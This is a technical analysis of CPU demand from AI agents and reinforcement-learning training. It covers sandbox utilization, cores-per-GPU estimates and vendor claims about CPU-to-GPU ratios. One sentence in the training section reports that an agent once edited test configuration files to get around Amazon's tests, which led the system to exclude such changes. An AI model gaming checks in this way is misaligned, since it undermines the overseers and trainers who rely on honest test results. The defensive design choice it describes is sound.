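Yang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin studied how this work moves between CPUs and GPUs, using production data from Azure and experiments with open-source agent frameworks. Swain (2026), in the Network World news report *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*, describes one controlled experiment in which a single workload led to 580 model calls and 552 tool calls and crossed between CPU and GPU hundreds of times.

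The researchers found that host CPUs had long quiet periods and then sudden bursts of tool work. Some GPUs were fully busy while others were idle. On average, both CPUs and GPUs had spare capacity, but either could temporarily hold up a task.

Both can be true because an agent alternates between the GPU and the CPU. If it spends five seconds on the GPU and three on the CPU in each round, the GPU is idle for three eighths of the time and the CPU for the rest. Running more agents fills these gaps, but sometimes many of them start their tests at the same moment and have to wait for cores. If an operator buys enough CPUs for these peaks, most of them are idle the rest of the time. If the operator buys too few, the GPUs run out of work whenever too many agents are waiting for their tools.

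Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in sandboxes. In their controlled tests with coding and command-line tasks, the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% of the time during tool calls. Data from about 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform also showed short peaks in CPU use, though the readings were only taken once per minute. An operator therefore can't conclude from low average utilization that it has enough CPUs, or from a short queue for cores that it needs to buy more.

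### Estimating the number of cores per GPU

Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives a way to estimate how many cores the tools need. In any system in a steady state,

```
work in progress = arrival rate × duration
```

If two customers enter a shop every minute and each stays for ten minutes, there are on average 20 customers in the shop. For agents, consider one GPU with these illustrative numbers:

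- The GPU completes four model calls per second, and each leads to one tool call.
- A model call takes five seconds, including the wait for the GPU.
- A tool call takes three seconds and keeps one core busy throughout.

On average, 4 × 5 = 20 model calls and 4 × 3 = 12 tool calls are in progress, so the GPU serves 32 agents at a time. A round of the loop takes eight seconds, close to the 8.3-second median on the commercial platform. The numbers were similar in one of Park and colleagues' tests, where 32 active sessions shared an H100 and the GPU typically processed 22 requests at once.

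The tools in this example keep 12 cores busy on average. The operator needs more than that because calls arrive unevenly. If the cores are to be busy 60% of the time, each GPU needs 12 / 0.6 = 20 of them. In general,

```
cores per GPU = r × t × c / u
```

where *r* is the number of tool calls per second per GPU, *t* is the length of a call in seconds, *c* is the average number of cores a call uses while it runs, and *u* is the share of time the operator wants the cores to be busy. This formula covers only the tools, so the cores that the host needs to run the model come on top.

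The answer changes enormously with the inputs. The table keeps the rate at four tool calls per second.

| Kind of tool call | Length | Cores used per call | Target utilization | Cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 s | 1 | 60% | 20 |
| The same, with little spare capacity | 3 s | 1 | 90% | 13 |
| The same, with much spare capacity | 3 s | 1 | 30% | 40 |
| Short file commands | 0.05 s | 1 | 60% | 0.3 |
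| Web searches | 3 s | 0.1 | 60% | 2 |
| Long test runs | 15 s | 2 | 60% | 200 |

The lengths are within the range in *SAGA*, from 50 milliseconds for running local code to more than 30 seconds for calls to web services. The highest result in the table is still 600 times the lowest, so any single number of cores per GPU for "agents" depends on strong assumptions about the tools.

The figure of 200 cores in the bottom row also assumes the GPU can serve enough agents. With 15-second tool calls, a round takes 20 seconds, so the GPU needs 80 agents to complete four model calls per second. Its memory may not hold all 80 agents' KV caches. If it can serve only 32 agents, the rate falls to 32 / 20 = 1.6 calls per second and the tools need 80 cores. The GPU then does only 40% as much work, and buying more CPUs wouldn't raise the rate because it is limited by the number of agents.

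Measured CPU use gives a narrower range. Based on averages from Choi and colleagues, 32 coding agents would keep about 7 cores busy and would need 12 cores at a target of 60% utilization. Web search agents would need 7 or 8, and agents that search a local text collection would need 46. These are virtual cores, so the number of physical cores would be lower. The coding average combines three very different benchmarks.

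The host CPUs in some GPU servers could supply 12 or 20 cores per GPU. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks have 44 per GPU, though the H100 machines in the Georgia Tech experiments have only 8. But tools running on the host would compete with its own work, even on separate cores, as in the tests by Siavashi and colleagues. Moving the tools to separate CPU servers avoids this competition and lets operators add cores without buying more GPUs. It also lets them keep code written by a model off the machines that run the model.

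Faster GPUs need more CPU cores because each GPU completes more model calls. In the example, a GPU that handles eight calls per second needs 40 cores to run the same tools. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of slower model replies on coding agents running on two cores. When replies took three times as long, the share of time periods in which the tools hit their CPU limit fell from 78% to 41%, because fewer tool calls overlapped.

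Some installations have far more CPU cores than any of these estimates. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test of SwarmX, a scheduling system for agents, on production equipment with nearly one million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, or almost 1,000 cores per GPU. We can't tell from the total how many of those cores the agents' tools needed.

### Sharing cores and packing sandboxes

Operators need fewer cores when many agents share them. Suppose tool calls in the example arrive independently and at random. If one GPU's agents have an average of 12 calls in progress and 20 cores to run them, more than 20 calls run at once only about 1.2% of the time. If 100 GPUs share one pool of CPU servers, the average is 1,200 calls, but the number varies much less relative to that average. The pool then needs only about 1,280 cores to run short just as rarely, or 13 per GPU instead of 20.

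Pooling works less well when all agents are busy at the same time. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* reports that arriving requests on a commercial platform fell to 17.6% of their daytime level on weekday nights. A pool large enough for daytime demand still has many idle cores at night, however many GPUs share it.

The savings also depend on how the operator assigns cores to sandboxes. A coding agent usually keeps its sandbox for the whole task because its files and running programs are there. If each of the 32 agents reserves a core for that time, the operator needs 32 cores, rather than the 12 estimated above for agents that share cores. NVIDIA's figure for its Vera CPU rack is about one software environment per core, which would leave most cores idle with agents like those Park and colleagues measured. Agents that use desktop programs may each need a larger share of a server.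 *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a training setup with 1,120 desktop environments on 70 CPU servers, or 16 per server, alongside 32 GPUs.

A server's disk or memory can reach its limit before the CPU does. In tests by Choi and colleagues, one coding benchmark slowed down because its programs wrote to the disk at nearly the disk's maximum speed, while the CPU still had spare capacity. The coding sandboxes used little memory, averaging 2 to 73 MB depending on the benchmark. But an earlier study of coding agents, AgentCgroup, found that memory was the main bottleneck. The number of sandboxes that fit on a server therefore depends on the programs they run.

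Sandboxes that share a CPU also slow each other down. Chang, Zhou and colleagues ran eight coding sandboxes on 128 cores and found that tasks took 22% longer when the sandboxes shared all the cores than when each had 16 of its own. Separate cores don't remove all the interference. Adiletta and colleagues found that the median task on a desktop CPU took about 20% longer with eight agents on eight separate cores than with one agent on one core. Operators can accept some slowdown if sharing saves enough cores, especially when the agents work in the background.

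Better scheduling can get more work out of a fixed number of cores. Choi and colleagues ran the three kinds of agent together on six cores. They gave three cores to the agents that search a local collection, two to the coding agents and one to the web search agents, instead of two to each kind. They also limited how many local searches could run at once. The average time per request fell by 32%, although web search became 28% slower. The same limit on simultaneous tool calls made coding tasks 2.76 times slower, because the tools spent more time waiting their turn than they saved by having less competition.

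### Pausing sandboxes and using idle cores

An idle sandbox uses almost no CPU, but it still holds memory and any cores reserved for it. Cloud providers can pause it by saving its state to storage, then restore it before the next tool call. Park and colleagues used recorded tool calls to calculate what this would cost a customer at AWS's prices for small virtual machines. Pausing after every call cut the charge for running the sandbox by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on.

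Waiting before pausing reduces the number of saves but means paying for more idle time. If saving and restoring cost nothing, the customer could cut the bill to about a third. The calculation uses one provider's prices, so cheaper snapshots could change the result. It also covers what a customer pays, and a provider that runs its own sandboxes would have different costs.

Another option is to leave the sandboxes on and use the idle cores for something else. Yang, Liu and colleagues propose a design called Agora, which runs an additional application on CPU capacity that the agents aren't using. This makes better use of the servers, but Adiletta and colleagues point out that it doesn't make the agents' own CPU work faster. It also requires useful work that can run on the same machines and release the cores when the next burst of tool calls arrives.

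## CPUs in reinforcement learning

Training an agent with reinforcement learning requires the same kinds of sandboxes and tools as running one, but many more at once, because the model makes many attempts at each batch of tasks.

### One pass through the training loop

Suppose a lab trains a coding model on a bug from an open-source program. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, a report on DeepSeek's sandbox platform, divide the training loop into three stages:

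1. The model attempts the task as an agent. GPUs generate its replies, and CPUs run its commands in a sandbox. Researchers call such an attempt a rollout.
2. A checker scores the attempt, for example by running the program's tests on CPUs.
3. GPUs update the weights so that the actions in successful attempts become more likely. The next attempts use the new weights.

Scoring often needs a sandbox of its own. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes Amazon's system, which copies the agent's changes into a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. It leaves out changes to the tests' configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to get around the tests. In two weeks, Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. About 60% of the sandboxes were for scoring.

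The CPU work depends on what the model is learning. Coding tasks involve compiling programs and running tests, and Wong and Patel also mention physics simulations. A model that learns to use a computer needs a whole virtual machine to practice on. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox system that can run up to 10,000 environments in parallel, including Android systems and Ubuntu desktops.

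### Why thousands of attempts run at once

In a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the group. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents with eight attempts per task, reports that with one agent program, 44.7% of groups all passed or all failed the first time through the tasks, and 51.4% did the last time. About half of the attempts therefore used GPUs and CPUs without contributing to the comparison within groups.

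Each update in that experiment covered about 64 tasks and 512 attempts in total, and the average attempt took 15 minutes. By Little's law, a lab that wanted to complete 512 attempts every ten minutes would have to keep almost 800 running at once. Larger jobs need far more. A single job at DeepSeek can request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

The number is this high partly because sandboxes stay open between commands. In a sample from Amazon's training runs, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model.

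### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In synchronous training, all attempts in a batch come from the current weights. The update can't start until the last attempt has finished, and the next batch can't start until the update is done, so a few slow attempts can delay both.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 attempts on eight GPUs, each GPU has its own copy of the model. Ninety attempts take 13 minutes, nine take 29 and one takes 53. *LEGO-RL* reports similar times for the median, the slowest 10% and the slowest 1%.

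| Time since the start | Attempts still running |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 minutes | 100 |
| 13 to 29 minutes | 10 |
| 29 to 53 minutes | 1 |

The average attempt takes 15 minutes, but the update has to wait 53 minutes for the last one to finish. Seven of the eight GPUs are idle for the last 24 minutes, which wastes 168 of 424 GPU-minutes, or 40%. The eighth is also idle whenever the last attempt is running a test. Faster CPUs would shorten the wait if the last attempt spends much of its time running tools, but more GPUs wouldn't.

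Earlier in the batch, a slow tool does less harm because the GPU can work on other attempts. Some training systems lose this advantage because they run tools in batches, and every attempt has to wait for the slowest tool before the model writes its next reply. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, found that this made the rollout stage up to 21.3% longer. According to *JigsawRL* (2026), GPUs can be idle for more than half of the total time when tools are slow, as they are for agents that search text collections.

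Besides CPUs, *TIDE* (2026) lists long answers and tasks with many turns as causes of slow attempts. In its tests on math problems and database queries, idle and poorly used GPUs wasted 17% to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step, or pass through the loop. In *LEGO-RL*, the agent's work, which combines model replies and commands, took 91.3% of the average attempt's time, while preparing the sandbox took 2.3% and scoring took 3.9%. Scoring took a median of four seconds, but the slowest 1% of scoring runs took more than 15 minutes, long enough to hold up a whole batch.

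### Measurements from training clusters

Gao and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, using 32 NVIDIA H800 GPUs. A normal training step took 366 seconds on average. Generating the model's replies took 54% of that time, updating its weights 23%, and starting the sandboxes 15%. When some sandboxes failed to start in time, the average step took 513 seconds. The researchers attribute slow starts to congested networks and to competition for CPUs and disks.

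In their production data, such failures happened about once every ten steps. At that rate, the average step in the experiment would take about 381 seconds, only 4% longer than a normal one.

The same researchers describe a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs for Alibaba's coding product Qoder. The GPUs that updated the weights spent up to 62% of a step waiting for finished attempts. Five times as many GPUs were generating attempts, so if those stayed busy, the waiting wasted about 10% of the cluster's GPU time. Gao and colleagues estimate that eliminating the wait could shorten training by at most 22%.

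At Amazon, GPUs spent 65% to 78% of step time waiting for attempts in three of four groups of production runs. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 steps from production and controlled experiments, identified the attempt that ended each wait, and measured how long each part of it took. Getting a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9% of step time. Getting a new sandbox for scoring took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running the tests took 8% to 11%, or 38% when the system ran two sets of tests. Getting sandboxes instantly would have removed only a small part of the wait, although it might also have let other attempts start earlier.

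Requests for sandboxes can fail for reasons other than a shortage of CPUs. In one group of Amazon's runs, 99.5% of these failures happened because the software that approves new sandboxes was unreachable. Requests also arrive in bursts. When two runs started together, they sent 132 requests in one second, compared with an average of 1.8.

### How many CPUs the sandboxes need

Most of the Amazon runs in the study used 16 GPUs. In one set of experiments, each run had 128 attempts in progress, and each attempt reserved two virtual cores. For a run with 16 GPUs, that comes to 16 virtual cores per GPU, plus those for scoring. But in a sample of sandboxes from various users, average CPU use was 10.5% of the reserved amount. At that rate, the attempts would keep fewer than two virtual cores per GPU busy.

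On one type of server in Amazon's cluster, memory limited the number of sandboxes more than CPU cores did. With 8 GB reserved for each sandbox, the server had enough memory for 21 and enough cores for 46. The sampled sandboxes used an average of 1.9% of the memory reserved for them.

DeepSeek packs its sandboxes much more tightly. One unit of its platform has nearly 160 servers with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory, and runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once, or almost 13 per core. This is possible because about 90% of sandboxes use 5% or less of the CPU capacity they request. If each sandbox reserved two virtual cores, as at Amazon, they would need about 380,000 physical cores, more than 12 times as many as the unit has. Some of DeepSeek's sandboxes probably do lighter work, so tighter packing may not explain the whole difference.

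Packing sandboxes tightly makes them interfere with each other more. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) ran 256 environments on one server and found that competition for CPUs and disks kept them from all running in parallel. DeepSeek gives priority to tasks with strict time limits, which reduced their slowdown from 45.2% to 17.3% in its tests.

According to Wong and Patel, the labs running out of CPUs in February 2026 needed them for reinforcement learning. Burke (2026), in *Can the CPU Market Meet Agentic AI Demand?*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, also links the CPU shortage to this kind of training. Both are analysts' accounts without measurements.

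The low average CPU use at Amazon and DeepSeek is consistent with these accounts, because reservations and sudden peaks can still use up the available cores. But it suggests that some labs could get by with fewer CPUs if they shared them better.

Labs also have good reason to pay more for CPUs. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs at list prices. Even at the higher figure, a lab would gain from doubling its sandbox capacity if this raised GPU output by 5%.

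### Updating without waiting for the last attempt

In asynchronous training, some GPUs update the weights with finished attempts while others keep generating new ones, starting another whenever one finishes. In the example above, the lab would complete 100 attempts about every 15 minutes instead of every 53, so training could be up to 3.6 times as fast. The real gain is smaller because the GPUs always have 100 attempts to serve, which slows each attempt, and because the updates need their own GPUs.

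In a 7.5-hour comparison in *LEGO-RL*, synchronous training completed three steps and asynchronous training completed seven, but the GPUs in the synchronous run updated the weights more slowly. After a correction for this, a step took an estimated 1.9 hours with synchronous training and 1.0 hour with asynchronous training. Gao and colleagues found that overlapping attempts and updates made steps 1.52 times as fast. In *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), GPU utilization averaged 93.2% with an asynchronous system and 45.2% with the widely used veRL framework, though better hardware scheduling also contributed to the difference.

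The drawback is that some attempts come from older weights, so the model learns from actions it might no longer take, which can make training unstable. Labs therefore limit how old the weights may be. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, allows weights up to four updates old, while Gao and colleagues allow one. When they allowed two, the model improved faster at first but took slightly longer to reach high scores. Raising the limit to as many as six made steps at most 1.22 times as fast as they were with a limit of one. Their system abandons attempts that exceed the limit, so the GPU and CPU work already done on them is lost.

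Asynchronous training also increases the demand for CPUs. In the synchronous example, the average sandbox is in use for only 28% of the 53 minutes. Asynchronous training starts a new attempt whenever one finishes, so all 100 sandboxes stay in use. The lab completes more attempts per hour, and each attempt requires the same CPU work as before. The GPUs that update the weights may still have to wait. In *LEGO-RL*, they waited for 40.8% of training time with one agent program and 66.1% with another. A lab can move some of these GPUs to generating attempts, but then it needs even more sandboxes.

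A lab can also start more attempts than the update needs and stop the rest once enough have finished. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this made the rollout stage up to 1.62 times as fast. But the lab still pays for the computing time used by unfinished attempts, and the model may see fewer examples of tasks that take a long time.

### Separate CPU pools and cached work

The *Qwen-CUA* system uses 512 GPUs, half for updating the weights and half for running the model, with up to 2,000 desktop environments on other machines. Sending data between the GPUs and separate sandbox servers adds little delay. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 0.02 seconds per exchange.

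At DeepSeek, a separate CPU pool also preserves agents' unfinished attempts when another job needs the GPUs. The company recently moved the program that controls each agent to its CPU platform, so an interrupted training job can reconnect and continue. In the meantime, DeepSeek pauses the sandboxes to free their memory.

DeepSeek sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines when its own servers are more than 80% busy. It therefore doesn't have to buy enough CPUs to meet peak demand, but it depends on cloud providers having CPUs to spare.

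Labs can also reduce the work of starting each sandbox. The files for one coding task often take up several gigabytes, but in DeepSeek's samples, agents used only 4% to 13% of them. Its platform therefore loads files when a program requests them. In a test with 8,192 sandboxes on ten servers, this cut the time to finish all tasks from more than 60 minutes to about 35. The files must still be stored, and those in use during one week took up more than 130 TB.

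When Amazon tried starting sandboxes in advance, the typical wait for a scoring sandbox fell from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but the CPU time reserved for sandboxes rose to 2.46 times its previous level because many of them went unused. Yan and colleagues found no clear improvement in training speed after the first step. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default.

Some tool calls don't need to run again. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) trains a model to detect misinformation in images and text. Before training, another model called the tools and stored their results, which cut the time per sample from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. Caching is harder for coding agents because their commands change the sandbox. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, a simple cache returns the old text. *TVCACHE* (2026) avoids this by tracking the sandbox's state as well as the command.

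### Graders that run on GPUs

Some tasks have no test that a CPU can run, so labs use a second language model to score the attempts. This moves the scoring from CPUs to GPUs, which may be mostly idle between attempts. Gao and colleagues set aside four of 32 GPUs for a grader with seven billion weights and found that it used an average of only 7.4% of the four GPUs' capacity.

In a test on 16 GPUs, moving the grader to a shared service outside the training cluster freed four GPUs to generate attempts, and the rollout stage fell from 158 to 77 seconds. The grader still needs GPUs, but other users of the service can share them.

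A lab short of CPUs could also use a model to score code, but it would give up the more direct evidence from running the program. It probably wouldn't save money either. A scoring model that uses four of 32 GPUs takes up 12.5% of them, whereas all of the sandboxes in Amazon's runs cost at most 4% as much as the GPUs.

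## How the ratio of CPUs to GPUs has changed

Companies that sell CPUs often sum up the demand from agents and training in one ratio, such as one CPU for every four GPUs. But "CPU-to-GPU ratio" can refer to at least four quantities:

- the number of CPU chips per GPU inside a server, which covers only host CPUs
- the number of CPU chips per GPU across a data center, which also covers CPU servers
- the number of CPU cores per GPU, which depends on the CPU model as well as the number of chips
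- the watts of CPU equipment per watt of GPU equipment

One of these ratios can change a lot while another stays the same. For example, adding a building full of CPU servers gives a data center more CPU chips, cores and watts per GPU, but does not change the number of host CPUs in each GPU server.

### Host CPUs in each server

The number of host CPUs is the easiest to check, because it is part of a server's design.

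| System | CPUs and accelerators | CPU-to-accelerator ratio, in chips | CPU cores per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX H100 (Hopper) | 2 and 8 | 1:4 | 14 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 (Grace Blackwell) | 36 and 72 | 1:2 | 36 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 36 and 72 | 1:2 | 44 |
| AMD MI455X tray | 1 and 4 | 1:4 | up to 64 |
| Amazon Trainium3 tray | 1 and 4 | 1:4 | 48 |
| Google TPUv7 server | 2 and 8 | 1:4 | depends on the CPU model |

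The NVIDIA rows use the company's own specifications. Wong and Patel list the chips in the other three systems. The core counts for AMD's Venice CPU (256) and Amazon's Graviton5 (192) come from *The Great Rebalance*, an article by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce.

NVIDIA's DGX H100, introduced in 2022, had one CPU for every four GPUs, the same ratio as the newest AMD, Amazon and Google systems in the table. NVIDIA moved to one CPU for every two GPUs with Grace Blackwell and kept that ratio with Vera Rubin.

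According to Wong and Patel, NVIDIA designed Grace so that GPUs could use the CPU's memory for the KV cache, which requires a very fast link between the two chips. So some of the additional host CPUs are there for their memory as well as their processing power.

The number of cores per GPU has risen more steadily than the number of CPU chips per GPU. Between the DGX H100 and Vera Rubin, chips per GPU doubled and cores per GPU tripled. AMD's new tray has the same chip ratio as the DGX H100 but up to 4.6 times as many cores per GPU. Core counts also vary among servers with the same GPU. The H100 machines in the Georgia Tech experiments had only eight cores per GPU, fewer than the DGX H100.

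The ratio also depends on which chips count as CPUs. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs, or 1:2. Including the 18 processors in its network cards raises the count to 54 CPUs, or 3:4. Not every Rubin GPU goes into such a rack. NVIDIA has also chosen Intel's Xeon 6 as the host for an eight-GPU Rubin system, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the first quarter.

### One site, four ratios

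At Microsoft's Fairwater site, a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about 1:6. This is one of the few published figures for an actual AI site, but it is only a rough comparison of CPUs with GPUs, because the 48 megawatts include storage and the 295 megawatts include the host CPUs in the GPU servers. Both numbers also appear to be capacities, so the equipment may use less power.

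To relate this to the other ratios, suppose a site has the same two power figures but different equipment. Its GPU building follows NVIDIA's design for Rubin, in which a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 GPUs, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts. In its CPU building, half of the power goes to CPU chips and the rest to storage, memory and cooling. The chips are Intel's Clearwater Forest, which TrendForce lists with 288 cores and a rating of about 450 watts.

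The GPU building then has 118,000 GPUs and 59,000 host CPUs. The other building has about 53,000 CPUs.

| What we count | Result for the imagined site |
|---|---|
| CPU chips per GPU in a server | 1:2 |
| CPU chips per GPU across the site | about 1:1 |
| CPU cores per GPU across the site | about 170 |
| Watts in the CPU building per watt in the GPU building | about 1:6 |

So a site could have almost one CPU per GPU while its CPU building has only a sixth of the GPU building's power. With Intel's Diamond Rapids, which has up to 256 cores and is rated at up to 650 watts, the site would have about 0.8 CPUs and 124 cores per GPU. Wong and Patel mention "tens of thousands of CPUs" in connection with Fairwater, so the assumed number is at least the right order of magnitude. We can't infer Fairwater's actual ratio of CPUs to GPUs from this, because its GPUs are not Rubins and the split between CPUs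 and storage is a guess.

Wong and Patel expect that clusters with newer GPUs may need a higher ratio than 1:6 in watts, because accelerators are improving faster than CPUs in the work they do per watt. If the mix of work stays the same,

```
new ratio in watts = old ratio × (GPU improvement / CPU improvement)
```

For example, if a new GPU does three times as much work per watt and a new CPU 1.5 times as much, the ratio doubles from about 1:6 to 1:3.

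### Intel's move from 1:8 to 1:4

The most quoted claim about the ratio comes from Intel's earnings call of April 23, 2026, but news reports disagree about who made it. TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU* quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as saying that the ratio "used to be 1 to 8, and now it's 1 to 4", and that he expects it to move "towards parity or even better". A summary of the call by the financial news site MarketBeat also credits Tan. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure* instead credits David Zinsner, the chief financial officer.

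Zinsner made a different claim on the same call when asked about the size of the CPU market. He put training at seven to eight GPUs per CPU and inference, which means running a finished model, at three to four. For agents, he thought the ratio might reach one to one or "even flip in the other direction a little bit" (quoted in Malik, *Intel Just Had One Of Their Biggest Earnings Calls Ever*). Oreskovic (2026) reports the same figures in *Intel CEO Lip Bu Tan crushed Wall Street targets*.

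Tan described a change over time, while Zinsner described a difference between kinds of work. That difference could explain the change if customers now use a larger share of their GPUs for inference and agents. Suppose six of every seven GPUs are in systems with one CPU per eight GPUs, and the seventh runs agents and has its own CPU. The seven GPUs then have 6/8 + 1 = 1.75 CPUs, a ratio of one CPU to four GPUs. A fairly small share of agent work could therefore double the average number of CPUs per GPU without any change to the other systems.

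The starting point of 1:8 is harder to explain. CPU servers only add CPUs, so a data center can't have fewer CPUs per GPU than its GPU servers have on average. If every GPU server had two CPUs for eight GPUs, the ratio would be 1:4 even without any CPU servers. For it to be 1:8, many GPU servers would have to have only one CPU for eight GPUs, or Intel would have to be counting differently, for example by treating a two-CPU server as one host.

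Popular GPU servers already had one CPU for every four GPUs in 2022, so a change in server design alone can't explain the move from 1:8 to 1:4. The ratios may reflect what Intel's customers order or the growth of separate CPU servers, or they may be only rough averages.

Zinsner's low figure for training also needs a qualification. It seems to describe pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning, which needs many more CPUs.

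Intel has an interest in these claims, because a higher ratio means a larger market for its main product. In his prepared remarks, Tan said that the shift was "not just our wishful thinking" and that he had heard about it from customers. In the same remarks, he said the ratio is "moving back towards the CPU" but gave no numbers.

### Parity by adding CPU racks

AMD sells both CPUs and GPUs, so it can profit from either, but it too has a large CPU business to promote. In *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation*, published on May 7, 2026, AMD senior vice president Dan McNamara wrote that chatbots needed one host CPU for every four to eight GPUs. With agents, he saw the ratio moving toward 1:1, and in some cases to more CPUs than GPUs. In the same article, AMD raised its forecast for annual growth in the server CPU market from 18% to more than 35%.

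McNamara expects operators to add whole racks of CPU servers beside the GPU racks rather than put more CPUs into GPU servers. AMD's MI455X tray is consistent with this, since it keeps the old ratio of one CPU to four GPUs.

Each AMD tray has four GPUs and needs three more CPUs to reach parity, or one CPU per GPU. AMD's new all-CPU rack, Helion, holds up to 144 Venice CPUs (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*), so one rack could bring 48 trays, with 192 GPUs, to parity. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack needs 36 more CPUs, so one of NVIDIA's 256-CPU racks is enough for seven GPU racks.

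Reaching one CPU per GPU therefore requires much less additional equipment than it might seem. The same ratio can also provide very different amounts of processing power, depending on the CPU. If all the CPUs are Veras, each GPU has 88 CPU cores, half of which are already in the GPU racks. With the largest Venice chips, it has 256.

TrendForce puts the current ratio of CPUs to GPUs at 1:4 to 1:8 and expects 1:1 to 1:2 where customers use agents. The forecast covers deployments for agents, so it isn't an average for all AI data centers. TrendForce doesn't sell CPUs, but it doesn't show a calculation for its forecast. It cites Arm's estimate of cores per gigawatt and the 90.6% maximum from Raj and colleagues as support. The 90.6% figure is a share of time, so it can't be converted directly into a number of chips.

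A buyer can learn little from a single CPU-to-GPU ratio about which kind of CPU to order, because the ratio combines CPUs that do different jobs. *From host node to heterogeneous rack*, Bhattacharjee's post on the website of Arm, whose CPU designs many cloud companies use, separates host CPUs from "worker" CPUs, which run agents between model calls. It also divides the hosts into those for reading prompts and those for generating answers. A service with long prompts and short answers may need more of the hosts that handle prompts, while one with many cooperating agents may need far more worker CPUs.

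### Testing Arm's cores per gigawatt

In March 2026, Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, estimated that a typical AI data center has around 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt and that agents would raise this to about 120 million, according to Tom's Hardware. He was speaking at the launch of Arm's first chip of its own, a 136-core CPU for AI data centers. Arm now expects to sell $2 billion worth of that chip in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *Arm’s third-quarter revenue forecast above estimates but investors unimpressed*.

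NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data center is a check on the 30 million figure. Scaled up to a gigawatt, it would have 400,000 Rubin GPUs and 200,000 host CPUs with 88 cores each, or 17.6 million cores. The processors in the network cards would add another 6.4 million, for a total of 24 million.

| Cores per gigawatt | Total | Per GPU, with 400,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's design, host CPUs only | 17.6 million | 44 |
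| The same, with the network cards | 24 million | 60 |
| Arm's estimate for a typical data center | 30 million | 75 |
| Arm's estimate with agents | 120 million | 300 |

Arm's current figure is therefore plausible if it includes some CPU servers. Subtracting the hosts' cores leaves 12.4 million for those servers, or 31 per GPU. The comparison is rough because most AI data centers in March 2026 had GPUs older than Rubin, and neither Tom's Hardware nor TrendForce explains which equipment Arm counted.

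Clearwater Forest's power rating works out to about 1.6 watts per core, and Diamond Rapids' to about 2.5. At those rates, 120 million cores would draw 188 or 305 megawatts, which is 19% or 30% of the gigawatt. A data center could supply that, so power doesn't rule out Arm's estimate.

But a site that can't draw more than one gigawatt would have to give up some GPUs. Let *G* be the number of Rubin GPUs, each with 44 host cores and needing 2.5 kilowatts with its share of everything else in the building. If *w* is the power per additional CPU core in watts, then

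```
2,500 × G + w × (120,000,000 − 44 × G) = 1,000,000,000
```

With Clearwater Forest, *G* is about 334,000, or 16% fewer GPUs than in NVIDIA's design. With Diamond Rapids, it is about 291,000, or 27% fewer. The actual reduction would probably be larger because the calculation leaves out the memory, networking and cooling that the additional CPUs need. Idle cores would draw less than their rated power, but an operator still has to plan for peak demand.

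Arm's estimate implies a CPU-to-GPU power ratio between about 1:4 and 1:2, before counting memory and cooling for the additional CPUs. Microsoft planned a ratio of 1:6 at Fairwater, including storage, so Arm's estimate would give CPUs a larger share of the power.

The estimate of 120 million CPU cores per gigawatt also doesn't fit well with TrendForce's forecast, although TrendForce cites both. At 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt, it works out to 300 cores per GPU. The largest 2026 CPU in TrendForce's list has 288 cores, so one CPU per GPU would fall just short of 300, and one CPU for every two GPUs would provide at most 144 cores per GPU. If the operator filled its CPU servers with Arm's 136-core chip, the site would need about 2.4 CPUs per GPU. The two estimates would be closer if GPUs used less power, because each gigawatt would then support more of them.

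The highest estimate in the section on agents was 200 CPU cores per GPU, for long test runs. Reaching 300 would require even heavier tool use, or an operator that reserves cores for idle sandboxes.

Tom's Hardware attributes the expected increase partly to agents sending queries at more than 15 times the rate of human chatbot users. That alone wouldn't raise the ratio of CPUs to GPUs, because 15 times as many queries with the same work per query would require 15 times as many of both. The number of CPU cores per gigawatt rises only if agents need more CPU work for each unit of GPU work. They often do, but the query rate doesn't measure how much more.

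### Updates later in 2026

In July, Intel's second-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) referred to rising "general-purpose server CPU density" as customers move to AI agents, but gave no ratio.

Reports on the third-quarter calls don't mention a revised ratio from either Intel or AMD. After Intel's call on October 29, Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* reported that the company expected AI systems with many CPUs to add considerable demand in 2027. On AMD's call on November 3, chief executive Lisa Su said cloud providers had added significant CPU capacity for agents, according to Kovar. She also said the first Helion racks would ship that quarter. AMD is acting on its forecast by launching the racks, but the launch doesn't show how many customers will build at 1:1.

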